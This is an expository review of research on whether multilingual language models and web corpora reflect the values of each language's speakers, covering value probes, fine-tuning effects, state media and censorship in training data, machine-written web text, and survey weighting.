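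Historians face an extreme form of this problem, since a model trained on text about the Second World War can't easily represent someone in 1910. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on old texts produced prose that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. It tentatively concludes that a model may have to be trained only on texts from the period. A few such models now exist. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930.

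*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best at judging which of several given answers was most likely. When the models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better, but no model was fully convincing. Like the first test, the studies by Chu and colleagues and Ahnert and colleagues rely on the likelihood of given answers.

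These tests measure whether an answer fits the writing of the period, not whether most people at the time would have agreed with it. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had present-day participants talk to Talkie and predict its moral judgements, but state that such conversations don't establish what people believed before 1930. Training a model only on a group's own text keeps out later knowledge and the views of outsiders, but the model still learns only from what was printed and preserved.

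## Do multilingual language models carry the values of each language's speakers?

Tian and colleagues trained a separate model for each group. A multilingual model might make that unnecessary, because its training text includes a great deal written by Koreans, Greeks, Turks and many others. If people's values show in what they write, the model might answer a question in each language roughly as that language's speakers would. A researcher could then estimate the values of dozens of groups just by translating a questionnaire.

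Tests since 2022 have mostly found that multilingual language models do not carry the values of each language's speakers. Models answer differently in different languages, but the differences seldom match those between the speakers. Naming a nationality in the question matches a group's values better than switching languages does, though it draws on what the model has read about the group, which the group itself may not have written.

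### From a survey question to a probe

A model such as BERT can't fill in a questionnaire, because all it does is predict missing words. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, therefore turned survey questions into probes, which here are sentences with a gap. Hofstede's questionnaire asks how important it is to have sufficient time for one's personal or home life. The probe is "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and the score compares two words that could fill the gap:

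score = log P(important) − log P(unimportant)

P(important) is the probability that the model gives to the word "important". Suppose that in German it gives "wichtig" (important) a probability of 0.12 and "unwichtig" (unimportant) 0.03. The score is the log of their ratio, which is log 4, or about 1.39. If the matching Korean words get 0.02 and 0.01, the Korean score is log 2, or about 0.69. The rest of the probability goes to words such as "difficult", which don't affect the score. Personal time seems to matter more to German speakers on these figures.

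However, the score also depends on how common the two words are. Suppose "wichtig" is three times as likely as "unwichtig" in any German sentence of this form, while the two Korean words are equally likely. Then log 3, or 1.10, of the German score comes from word frequency and not from personal time. Subtracting it leaves 0.29 for German and 0.69 for Korean, which reverses the order. Arora and colleagues made no such correction. The omission matters more for the World Values Survey, where they averaged the scores of all questions in a category, than for some of Hofstede's dimensions, whose formulas subtract one answer about importance from another, so an offset common to both cancels out.

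Many of the probes are also not about values. One is about whether there is "abundant" or "no" corruption in "my country", another about whether "my" health is good or bad, and another about how often people sell drugs in "my neighbourhood". A survey respondent answers these from experience, but a language model has no such experience, so its answer can only reflect which word usually follows such a phrase.

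The researchers translated each probe by filling its gap with an answer word, running the whole sentence through Google's translation service, and then finding and removing the translated answer word. Native speakers of six of the languages rated how well 26 of the translated probes preserved the original meaning. The average rating was 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Bengali had the lowest, at 4.0. Mistranslation is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but an accurate translation can still use a rarer word.

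### Thirteen languages and thirteen countries

Arora and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the hypothesis. They chose 13 languages spoken mainly in one country or a small region, and matched each to a country. The languages were Romanian, Greek, Urdu (Pakistan), Farsi (Iran), Tagalog (the Philippines), Indonesian, German, Malay, Bengali (Bangladesh), Serbian, Turkish, Vietnamese and Korean. Some matches are rough, since most Pakistanis grow up speaking a language other than Urdu and tens of millions of Bengali speakers live in India.

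They tested three models on 24 questions from Hofstede and 238 from the World Values Survey. Two of the models, mBERT (the multilingual BERT that Tian and colleagues started from) and XLM, were trained on Wikipedia in about 100 languages. The third, XLM-R, was trained on 2.5 terabytes of web pages.

The answers differed between languages. With the World Values Survey questions, between 42% and 51% of the 78 pairs of countries had significantly different scores, depending on the model. With Hofstede's six dimensions, the share was between 0% and 10%, partly because a test on six numbers can detect little. Arora and colleagues take the differences as a sign that the models preserve cultural differences. But unequal word frequencies would also produce differences, so a comparison with surveys is needed to tell whether the answers reflect the speakers' values.

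For each dimension or category, they calculated the rank correlation between the model's scores and the survey's scores across the 13 countries. None of the 51 correlations was statistically significant. They ranged from −0.44 to 0.38 for Hofstede and from −0.38 to 0.50 for the World Values Survey. The average correlation over the eleven World Values Survey categories was 0.15 for mBERT, 0.06 for XLM and −0.01 for XLM-R. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest relation. But averages this close to zero make a strong one unlikely.

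The researchers also tried scoring only one of the two answer words, in case the subtraction had hidden a relation. This gave 7 significant correlations out of 102, where chance alone would give about 5, and 2 of the 7 were negative.

They also calculated correlations within each country. Those over Hofstede's six dimensions mean little, even when they are as strong as XLM-R's 0.99 for Pakistan or XLM's −0.83 for Turkey. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) points out that Hofstede's published scores include an unreported constant that can differ for each dimension, so the order of the dimensions within a country is not meaningful.

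If models absorbed values from text, two models trained on much the same text should produce similar scores. The correlations between mBERT's and XLM's scores averaged 0.17 for Hofstede's dimensions, ranging from −0.41 to 0.67. They averaged 0.43 for the World Values Survey categories, but the correlation for religious values was only 0.09. The two models' scores correlated more with each other than with the surveys. One possible reason is that both models received the same translated probes, so an unusual answer word in one language would have pushed both scores the same way.

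### Languages share one set of parameters

A multilingual model uses nearly all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every language. Developers share the parameters so that the model can apply what it learned from languages with millions of Wikipedia articles to languages with far fewer, such as Tagalog, which had about 43,000 in 2022. But this sharing may also carry the opinions of other languages' speakers into the model's Tagalog text.

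A simple formula for pooling evidence shows how this could hide a group's views. Suppose 20% of the relevant sentences in one language support a claim, compared with 80% in all other languages together. A statistician with n sentences in the language, who gives the other languages the weight of k sentences, would estimate

estimate = (n × 0.2 + k × 0.8) / (n + k)

If k is 3,000, the estimate is 0.26 for a language with 27,000 sentences but 0.65 for one with 1,000. Speakers of the second language then seem to support the claim, although its writers mostly reject it. Language models don't follow this formula, but sharing parameters across languages could have a similar effect.

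Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, tested whether training a model in one language changes its answers in others. They used mT5, another multilingual model, with 237 of the same probes in the same 13 languages. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian and counted how many answers changed from one option to the other. The sentences came from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. Each source supplied the same sentences in all four languages, so a difference between the effects of Korean and Russian could not come from the subject matter. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on English news from the left-leaning New Yorker, Reuters or the right-leaning Fox News.

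Training on Wikipedia and news texts in one language changed between 7% and 35% of the answers in the others, and training on religious texts changed between 9% and 43%. For any one test language, the same answers tended to change whatever the training language was, and only 14% of the changes occurred with just one training language. The results therefore don't show that Korean text, for example, put Korean values into the model's German answers. Among the news sources, the neutral Reuters articles caused the most changes. The changes seem more likely to come from near-ties between options than from new opinions in the model. If two options are almost equally probable, nearly any further training can reverse their order.

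Choenni and colleagues then traced each change to the 100 training sentences that had contributed most to it. Fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other, although the same verses should have been influential in Korean and in Russian if their meaning had caused the changes. When the researchers kept the training language the same and compared test languages, up to 62% of the influential sentences were the same for Russian and 49% for Korean. They conclude that the sentences' content may not be the main reason for the changes.

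Fine-tuning also moved the model's answers towards or away from real survey results. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the correlation between the model's answers in a country's language and that country's survey answers, averaged over the training languages.

| Test language and country | After Bible text | After Quran text |
|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Urdu, Pakistan | −0.11 | −0.08 |
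| Serbian, Serbia | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | −0.14 | −0.15 |

In three of the four languages, the model's answers moved away from the survey of the language's own country. The Vietnamese answers moved closer to the German survey instead, by 0.15 and 0.19. These are within-group correlations over all the questions, so a rise may only mean that the model's answers came closer to what most people everywhere say. Even after the improvements, the correlations remained low.

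Still, the model keeps some differences between the languages. Different answers changed in each test language, and Choenni and colleagues suspect that the model stores cultural information separately for each. They also found that training on all four languages together kept the test languages more distinct than training on one. The similarities between languages were then closer to those between the real countries.

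### Does better language ability help?

These early models were small, and a model that writes fluent Danish might better reflect what Danes think. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* with three of Google's Gemma models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They prompted the models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese.

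Rystrøm and colleagues asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to report what they said, rather than to give its own opinion. The prompt named no country, so the language was the only hint. Another model labelled each imagined reply as for or against, and the share in favour became the estimate. The researchers then correlated these shares with the results of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart across topics such as work, family, religion and security.

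Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the surveys better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched significantly worse. Each trend is based on three models, so one unusual model could change it. But if better language skills automatically improved cultural match, the two families should not have differed this much.

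The best correlations were only about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the comparison correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95. Another country's survey would therefore usually be a better guide to what Danes think than a model's answers in Danish. Tian and colleagues' Chinese and Japanese models had the same weakness.

Part of the problem is noise. Rystrøm and colleagues measured how consistently a model answered questions on the same topic when the wording changed. This self-consistency predicted the match with surveys better than language ability did. More consistent models match surveys better partly because random variation lowers any correlation. In every language, the models were less consistent than real survey samples, whose consistency was between 0.66 and 0.84.

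In Dutch, five of the six models were also closer to American survey results than to Dutch ones. The same was true of three models in Danish and none in Portuguese. The pattern differs so much between these three European languages that a general pull towards American values can't fully explain the errors.

### Changing the language or naming the nationality

A researcher can prompt a model in Turkish and can also tell it to answer as a Turkish person. *LLMs and Cultural Values* separated the effects of the two. It gave ten models from American, European and Chinese companies 63 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey, in eleven languages matched to eleven countries. Native speakers corrected the translations. The study collected 332,640 answers in late 2024 and early 2025.

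The researchers had to instruct the models to answer as a human. Without that instruction, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. They therefore compared three versions of each prompt: in the local language "from the perspective of a human", in the local language from the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person, and in English from that same national perspective. The table shows the correlations with Hofstede's scores across countries, averaged over the ten models.

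| Dimension | Local language, a human | Local language, named nationality | English, named nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Achievement | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Over all six dimensions, the average was 0.10 for the local language alone and 0.28 with the nationality added. Yet changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a nationality did. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) also found that the same model can express different values in Chinese and in English. The language therefore affects the answers, but mostly shifts them in directions unrelated to the speakers' values.

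The English prompts with a named nationality did best on these four dimensions, which weakens the case for the original hypothesis because they don't use the group's language. A model can answer them from what English-speaking outsiders have written about Turkey or Japan, and the answers sometimes read that way. When the researchers asked Gemini, as a Dutch person, about an ideal job, it described organising bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Hofstede's country scores are also published and widely discussed in English, so the models' answers may partly reflect memorised scores.

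Even when the prompt named a nationality, all ten models, whatever their country of origin, still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on social tolerance.

This tilt is strongest on the questions that divide countries most. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how much average answers vary between countries. For whether homosexuality is justifiable, it was 0.59 for people but 0.10 for models prompted in the local languages. For abortion, the figures were 0.45 and 0.07. For the importance of knowing about science in daily life, the models' answers varied more than people's, with a coefficient of 0.42 compared with 0.22.

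Some variation between languages may come from differences in the questionnaires' wording. The English survey asks about "having casual sex", while the official German version describes sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version describes sex outside marriage. A model could answer all three consistently and still seem to hold different views. The ten models are now out of date, and current ones may follow instructions about nationality better, but they may still not infer speakers' values from the language alone.

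### Claude's values in twenty languages

Surveys cover situations that rarely come up with a chatbot. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, measured the values Claude expressed in real use. It covered 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, spread evenly over 20 languages and three versions of Claude. An automated tool marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed. A statistical procedure then condensed the marks into four scales, based on which values tended to occur together.

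Claude's responses differed most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. A person who asks about a business plan in Hindi might therefore judge it differently from a person who asks about the same plan in Russian.

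This measurement describes Claude, not Hindi and Russian speakers. Anthropic did not compare its results with surveys, and it controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, which removed much of the users' contribution from the reported differences. The scales also concern how an assistant treats a customer, and someone who likes a warm reply does not necessarily rank benevolence above achievement in life.

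Anthropic doesn't know the cause. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or its training may have worked less well in languages with less data. The measurement may also contribute. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that a Claude model assigned the labels and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out language bias in them. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

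### What later training does to cultural content

A modern chatbot's answers also differ from its original corpus because developers continue training the model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good replies. In alignment, it learns which replies people or other models prefer. In reasoning training, it works through problems, mostly in mathematics. Any of these stages can change how the model answers a question about religion or divorce. Some developers also train on written principles. Pourdavood points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that specific groups of people write these principles, so the model may take on their cultural perspective.

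Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, measured how much cultural content each stage contains. They used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. The table shows the share of items that the model tagged as cultural in one dataset for each stage.

| Stage | Dataset | All items | Humanities and arts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% | 88% |
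| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 49% |
| Alignment | UltraFeedback | 18% | 36% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 26% |

Much of the drop comes from a change of subject. Mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged instruction data and 89% of the reasoning data, and mathematics problems seldom mention festivals or family customs. But the share also falls within the humanities, so the change of subject is not the only reason. (The last figure in that column rests on just 73 items.)

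Sahu and colleagues' counting method probably exaggerates the drop. They tagged whole documents for pretraining but only the user's side of each exchange for the later stages, and the user's side is usually much shorter, so it is less likely to contain a cultural reference. They also sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, so the 65% doesn't describe a typical model's pretraining data, which has a much larger share of English.

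"Cultural" is also a broad label that covers food, holidays, named entities and requests for translation. One item with this tag asks for a Brazilian Portuguese translation of a heading about a battle between a knight and a "Crescent King", and contains nothing about what Brazilians value. Human annotators often disagreed about the label, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.24 and 0.57 depending on the language. The difference between 65% and 0.8% is too large for this disagreement to explain, but smaller differences, such as 12% versus 18%, may not mean much.

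The study doesn't show that models forget what they learned in pretraining, and Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much of it later training overwrites. One of their experiments suggests that some of the knowledge is present but hard to retrieve. They fine-tuned a small multilingual model twice on the same examples, once with and once without labels for culture, place, subject, task and language. The labels raised its accuracy on a test of social norms from 65.4% to 73.4% but lowered it by one point on a test of everyday cultural facts.

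Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered, but not the share of its content that was cultural. Some languages correspond much more closely to one place than others. Among cultural items in the pretraining data with an identifiable location, 73% of those in Amharic were about Ethiopia and 63% of those in German were about Germany. The most common country in the Arabic items was Egypt, at 19%, and in the English items it was the United States, at 18%. Even if a model kept every language separate, its Arabic answers would therefore not reflect the views of a single country.

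### What looks like cultural knowledge

A chatbot asked for a story in French may write one with croissants and a Monsieur Léon. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how strongly such details suggest that the model has adopted a French point of view. They collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, including stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations. From the stories and reports, they extracted culturally specific items such as place names, dishes, festivals and, occasionally, values like individualism or collective dedication.

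Only 6.6% of the stories and reports contained any such item. The items that did occur seemed to fit the culture of the story's language. On a scale from 1 to 7, an automated judge rated their relevance to that culture 2.4 to 4.8 points higher than their relevance to the other two.

Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to guess which language a single item came from. With three languages, random guesses would be right a third of the time.

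| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original item | 99.1% |
| Its English translation | 72.1% |
| The translation with names masked | 55.8% |

The first result is unsurprising, since the classifier can recognize Chinese from its characters alone. After translation and masking, the classifier kept only about a third of its original advantage over chance. That remainder may not involve values, because masking removes names such as "Monsieur Léon" but may leave cultural cues such as "croissant". The test also can't show whether the stories' plots, or what the characters care about, differ between languages, because the researchers translated single items.

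The same caution applies to tests with fixed answers. Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, built a test from indigenous sources and had it verified by native speakers of Igbo, a major language of Nigeria. They found that multiple-choice questions let a model pass by matching patterns. Most of the models they tested showed poor knowledge of Igbo culture in English. Their knowledge was not significantly worse in Igbo, but the quality of their language was the main thing that declined. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more cultural knowledge when asked in Igbo.

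## Whose views does a corpus record?

Many members of a group write little or nothing in public, and those who do write choose their own topics. Governments and website owners then restrict some of the text, and the people who build a corpus discard more of it. Every estimate described so far assumes that the remaining text records what the group thinks, so even an estimate from a flawless model of that text could be wrong about the population.

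### Who writes, and how much

Twitter, the source of many of the corpora in earlier sections, had unusually young and educated users. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, compared them with the residents of American counties in the early to mid-2010s. In the average county, the median age was 39 and 22% of people had a bachelor's degree. Polls of Twitter users from around the same time implied that their median age was about 29 and that 43% had one.

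Many people with a social media account never post. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, asked participants in a large American survey for their Twitter names. Only 52% of the 15,160 valid accounts had ever posted a tweet. Among the people who had, 42% had written about Donald Trump and 17% about vaccines. Those who wrote about Trump did so 146 times on average, while those who wrote about vaccines did so 22 times.

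A few Twitter users write many tweets and the rest hardly any, according to the review *Sampling Twitter users for social science research*. A corpus that pools tweets gives someone with 1,000 tweets as much influence as 1,000 people with one each. Diaz, Gamon and colleagues (2016), in *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, compare Twitter to a survey in which an unrepresentative and constantly changing group of participants answer questions of their own choice as often as they like.

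### What people leave unsaid

*Comparing covariation among vaccine hesitancy and broader beliefs* points out that people volunteer their views on social media, whereas surveys ask for them. People have little reason to write about a view that nearly everyone shares. If 95% of a population think adults should look after their ageing parents, but the 5% who disagree are ten times as likely to write about it, the text will contain 50 statements against the rule for every 95 in favour. Support in the text will then be only 66%. The blog study by Shen and colleagues may show a similar effect, since bloggers wrote more about security in countries where people felt less safe.

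Text also contains views that its writers only report or even reject, as when a columnist sets out an opponent's argument before attacking it. Word vectors are trained on such sentences in the same way as on any others. A program that classifies writers' stances can identify some of these sentences, but the stance people take in public may still differ from the one they give in a survey.

### The same people on Twitter and in a survey

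Joseph and colleagues could measure this difference because they had both tweets and survey answers from the same people. They selected 1,372 tweets about Trump, face masks, lockdowns and Covid vaccines, written by 1,129 respondents. Two of the researchers read each tweet and judged whether its writer was for, against or neutral, and a third settled disagreements. When comparing these judgments with the survey answers, the researchers left out tweets that either reader had judged with no confidence at all.

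The readers identified almost none of the people whose survey answers were neutral, though these made up 44% of respondents for vaccines and 37% for lockdowns. This is partly because "neutral" included people who were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated. Still, a corpus in which mild and undecided views hardly appear will make a population look more divided than it is.

The readers also misjudged people with firm views, mostly by mistaking opponents for supporters. When a tweet seemed to oppose vaccines, its writer nearly always did. But about 30% of the people who seemed to favour vaccines or masks had opposed them in the survey.

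That 30% overstates how often this would happen in ordinary tweets, because Joseph and colleagues chose similar numbers of supporters and opponents. If the readers recognised every supporter, they must have mistaken about three in seven opponents for supporters. In the survey, 43% of respondents favoured vaccination and 14% opposed it. With that mix and the same rate of mistakes, only about 12% of apparent supporters would be opponents. But the estimate of opposition from the tweets would still be too low, at 14% of people with a firm view compared with 25% in the survey.

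Some people had changed their minds, for instance by accepting a vaccine they had first refused. But a person's answers in two waves of the survey agreed more often than their tweet and survey answer did over the same length of time, so opinion change explains only part of the mismatch. Most of the errors made people look more liberal than their survey answers did, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that norms on Twitter, which leaned left, affected what people were willing to post.

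Attitudes to lockdowns were especially hard to judge, because many tweets came from parents exhausted by homeschooling who may well have supported the policy. Since human readers made these judgements, a better language model would not necessarily be much more accurate.

### What governments remove and add

China has blocked the Chinese Wikipedia since 2015, and few people on the mainland use software to get around the block. Tian and colleagues trained their Chinese model on this Wikipedia, which therefore probably reflects the views of Chinese speakers elsewhere more than the views of those on the mainland. Mainland readers are more likely to use Baidu Baike, a similar encyclopedia with about 16 times as many entries. Its editors must register their real names, and reviewers check every edit before publication. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, editors may cite only government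 media.

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word vectors trained on Baidu Baike and Wikipedia. They measured whether the words for a topic were closer to words for stability and prosperity or to words for chaos and decline, and then repeated the test with a general list of positive and negative words. The table shows effect sizes, which are negative where Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

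| Topic | Stability or chaos | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

When Yang and Roberts used the *People's Daily*, a government newspaper, instead of Baidu Baike, most of the differences were in the same direction. The main exception was for people the party denounces, such as dissidents. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for their names to get reliable vectors. When they tried to create an entry on the activist Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error. Removing every mention of a dissident also removes the insults, and rare names can get misleading scores, as the study of American tweets showed.

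Yang and Roberts acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopedias also have different writers. The comparison also doesn't show which encyclopedia is closer to mainland opinion. Baidu Baike's editors are more likely to live on the mainland, but they can't publish whatever they think.

Yang and Roberts used both sets of vectors to classify news headlines as positive or negative. The Baidu Baike version rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia version did. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference, because their best classifier was right about 83% of the time with Baidu Baike and 82% with Wikipedia.

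Governments also add text of their own. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, the web collection used as the pretraining example in the previous section. They found matches in 1.64% of its 189 million documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the matching documents in place.

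To test whether such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, a small open model, further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. For questions about China, they found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, against about half the time for a control set of other questions. In a further test of 37 countries, models tended to be more favourable to a government in its national language where the press was less free.

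The last result is only a correlation, and people in some of these countries may really think better of their governments. But the training experiment shows that scripted news can produce the same pattern, so a favourable answer in Chinese is weak evidence of what Chinese speakers think of their government.

### What crawlers and filters keep

Most large web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically collected web pages. FineWeb is a cleaned version of its English pages, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched both datasets for pages from state media. They count editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media.

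Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent outlets telling crawlers not to collect their pages, which most controlled outlets did not do. (Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year. With the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.) State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so this shift alone would hardly change an estimate based on the whole English web, but it could greatly change one based on news.

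State media make up a much larger part of the text in some smaller languages. The table shows the share of each language's FineWeb-2 pages that comes from state media, and how much of that share comes from controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
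| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Li and colleagues found that 0.2% of the Chinese material came from state media, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different collections, and Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, so they missed copies on other sites.

Filters can exclude people as well as websites. Giorgi and colleagues point out that a program keeping only English text may reject tweets in African-American English because it doesn't recognise the dialect. They also left accounts with fewer than 30 posts out of their corpus, which makes the estimates for each person more reliable but removes the people who post least.

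### Pages that machines wrote or translated

A growing part of the web is no longer in people's own words. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of the pages a crawler could collect in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022, grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and then grew by 8.1 points a year. They corrected the estimate for the known error rates of AI detectors, which differ by language and type of site.

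The share was higher in English than in other languages. It was 11.6% on the sites with the most important links from other sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected sites. These include the sites of individuals, local organisations and small businesses, where researchers might otherwise hope to find ordinary people writing for themselves.

A page that AI has only edited may still express its owner's opinion, but text that AI wrote from scratch may express the model's leanings instead. For example, the models tested in eleven languages leaned towards the values of a few rich countries, and their text could carry that tendency into later corpora.

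Translation causes a similar problem, since a translated page expresses the views of someone who wrote in another language. In some small languages, machine-translated pages can make up much of the available text. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) divided web text by language and region and found 83 combinations in which all the text came from a single website, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine translations.

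### One language, many countries

Even if a corpus contained only what people sincerely wrote, its language would not show which country or culture the writers belonged to. Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to work out where the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 belong. They used only web addresses, which may contain a country ending such as ".uk" or a language setting such as "en-GB". They also built a table of known sites from earlier crawls.

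This method assigned a region to 25.6% of the documents, and the rest contained no usable clue. The labels describe a page's apparent connection to a region, not where its author lives, and they are often uncertain. Even among the labels with the highest confidence, only 41% matched the region declared on the page.

The documents with a known region are also not a random sample of the web. English from Britain is by far the largest group, with 1.33 billion documents, although the United States has about five times as many people. A likely reason is that British sites often use ".uk", while most American sites use ".com", which does not identify a country. A study limited to these documents would therefore give British writers too much weight.

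To compare regions that share a language, Al Ghussin and colleagues grouped the documents into topics and assigned each topic to one of 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, artifacts or values. They then measured the distance between two regions' mixes of categories. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and at least 0.69 for mixes that share no categories.

| Regions compared | Distance |
|---|---|
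| Arabic: Egypt and Morocco | 0.079 |
| English: India and the United States | 0.071 |
| Chinese: mainland China and Taiwan | 0.047 |
| Spanish: two regions | 0.035 |
| Random halves of one region's documents (95th percentile) | 0.002 |

All these distances are small but clearly larger than chance would produce, though their meaning is less clear. In a test, the final category labels matched the human annotators' labels on only 22% of the topics, although the annotators often disagreed with each other too. The random halves also come from the same websites, so they don't show how much the result depends on which sites the crawler found. This matters because in about a third of the regional collections, more than half the documents came from one site. Even a reliable difference between Egypt and Morocco would only reflect what people there write about, and wouldn't measure their opinions on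 those topics.

Estimating values from text poses different problems in different languages. One problem with English is that it is widely used to address foreigners. Russia is the second-largest source of English state media pages in FineWeb, after the United States. Its outlets describe Crimea as having "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it. Neither description is evidence of what native English speakers believe.

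In a Spanish corpus, the mix of countries can distort the average. Mexico has almost three times as many people as Spain, so a corpus with equal amounts of text from both gives each Spaniard almost three times the weight of each Mexican. The mix of countries also matters in Arabic, where a large share of text comes from controlled outlets, so part of any regional difference may be a difference between governments. Even text from a single country mixes regions, religions and generations that may have little in common.

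### Can weights correct the sample?

Pollsters also work with unrepresentative samples, and their standard remedy is post-stratification, which Kozlowski and colleagues applied to their survey. It divides people into cells, such as age groups, estimates support within each cell, and weights the results by the cells' shares of the population. In the notation of *Bounding MrP* (2026), the estimate for a population g is

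θ_g = Σ π_c y_c

where π_c is the share of the population in cell c and y_c is the average opinion in that cell.

Suppose 80% of writers are young, but only 40% of the population are. Support for a policy is 70% among the young and 30% among the old. The raw estimate of support from the text is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62%. Weighting the two age groups by their shares of the population gives 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46%, which is less than a majority.

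The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 100 writers, the 20 old ones now determine 60% of the result, and the standard error rises from about 4.9 to 6.5 percentage points. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MrP) reduces this problem by first fitting a statistical model that uses data from similar cells to help estimate the small ones.

Corrections of this size also occur in practice. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reanalysed a survey that recruited its participants through Twitter. Of the 4,364 women married to men, 46% had kept their surname. The estimate for the whole population was 29% with MrP and 26% with another weighting method.

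The same approach can work with text if a language model guesses each author's characteristics, as in the polling study by Cerina and Duch. Cerina (2025) tried this in *PoSSUM* with 1,054 users of X (formerly Twitter) before the 2024 American presidential election. The estimates gave the right winner in 50 of the 51 contests (the 50 states and the District of Columbia). This is a good result, but repeating the 2020 outcome would have got 45 right, and the language model received the 2020 results as background. Estimates of values can rarely start from such a recent and exact record.

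Giorgi and colleagues tested weighting on a much larger scale, with tweets by 6 million people in 2,041 American counties. They inferred each person's age, gender, income and education from their language, and weighted the tweets to match the census. They then used the tweets to predict heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and self-rated health in each county. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual figures.

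| Weights | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Education | 0.648 |
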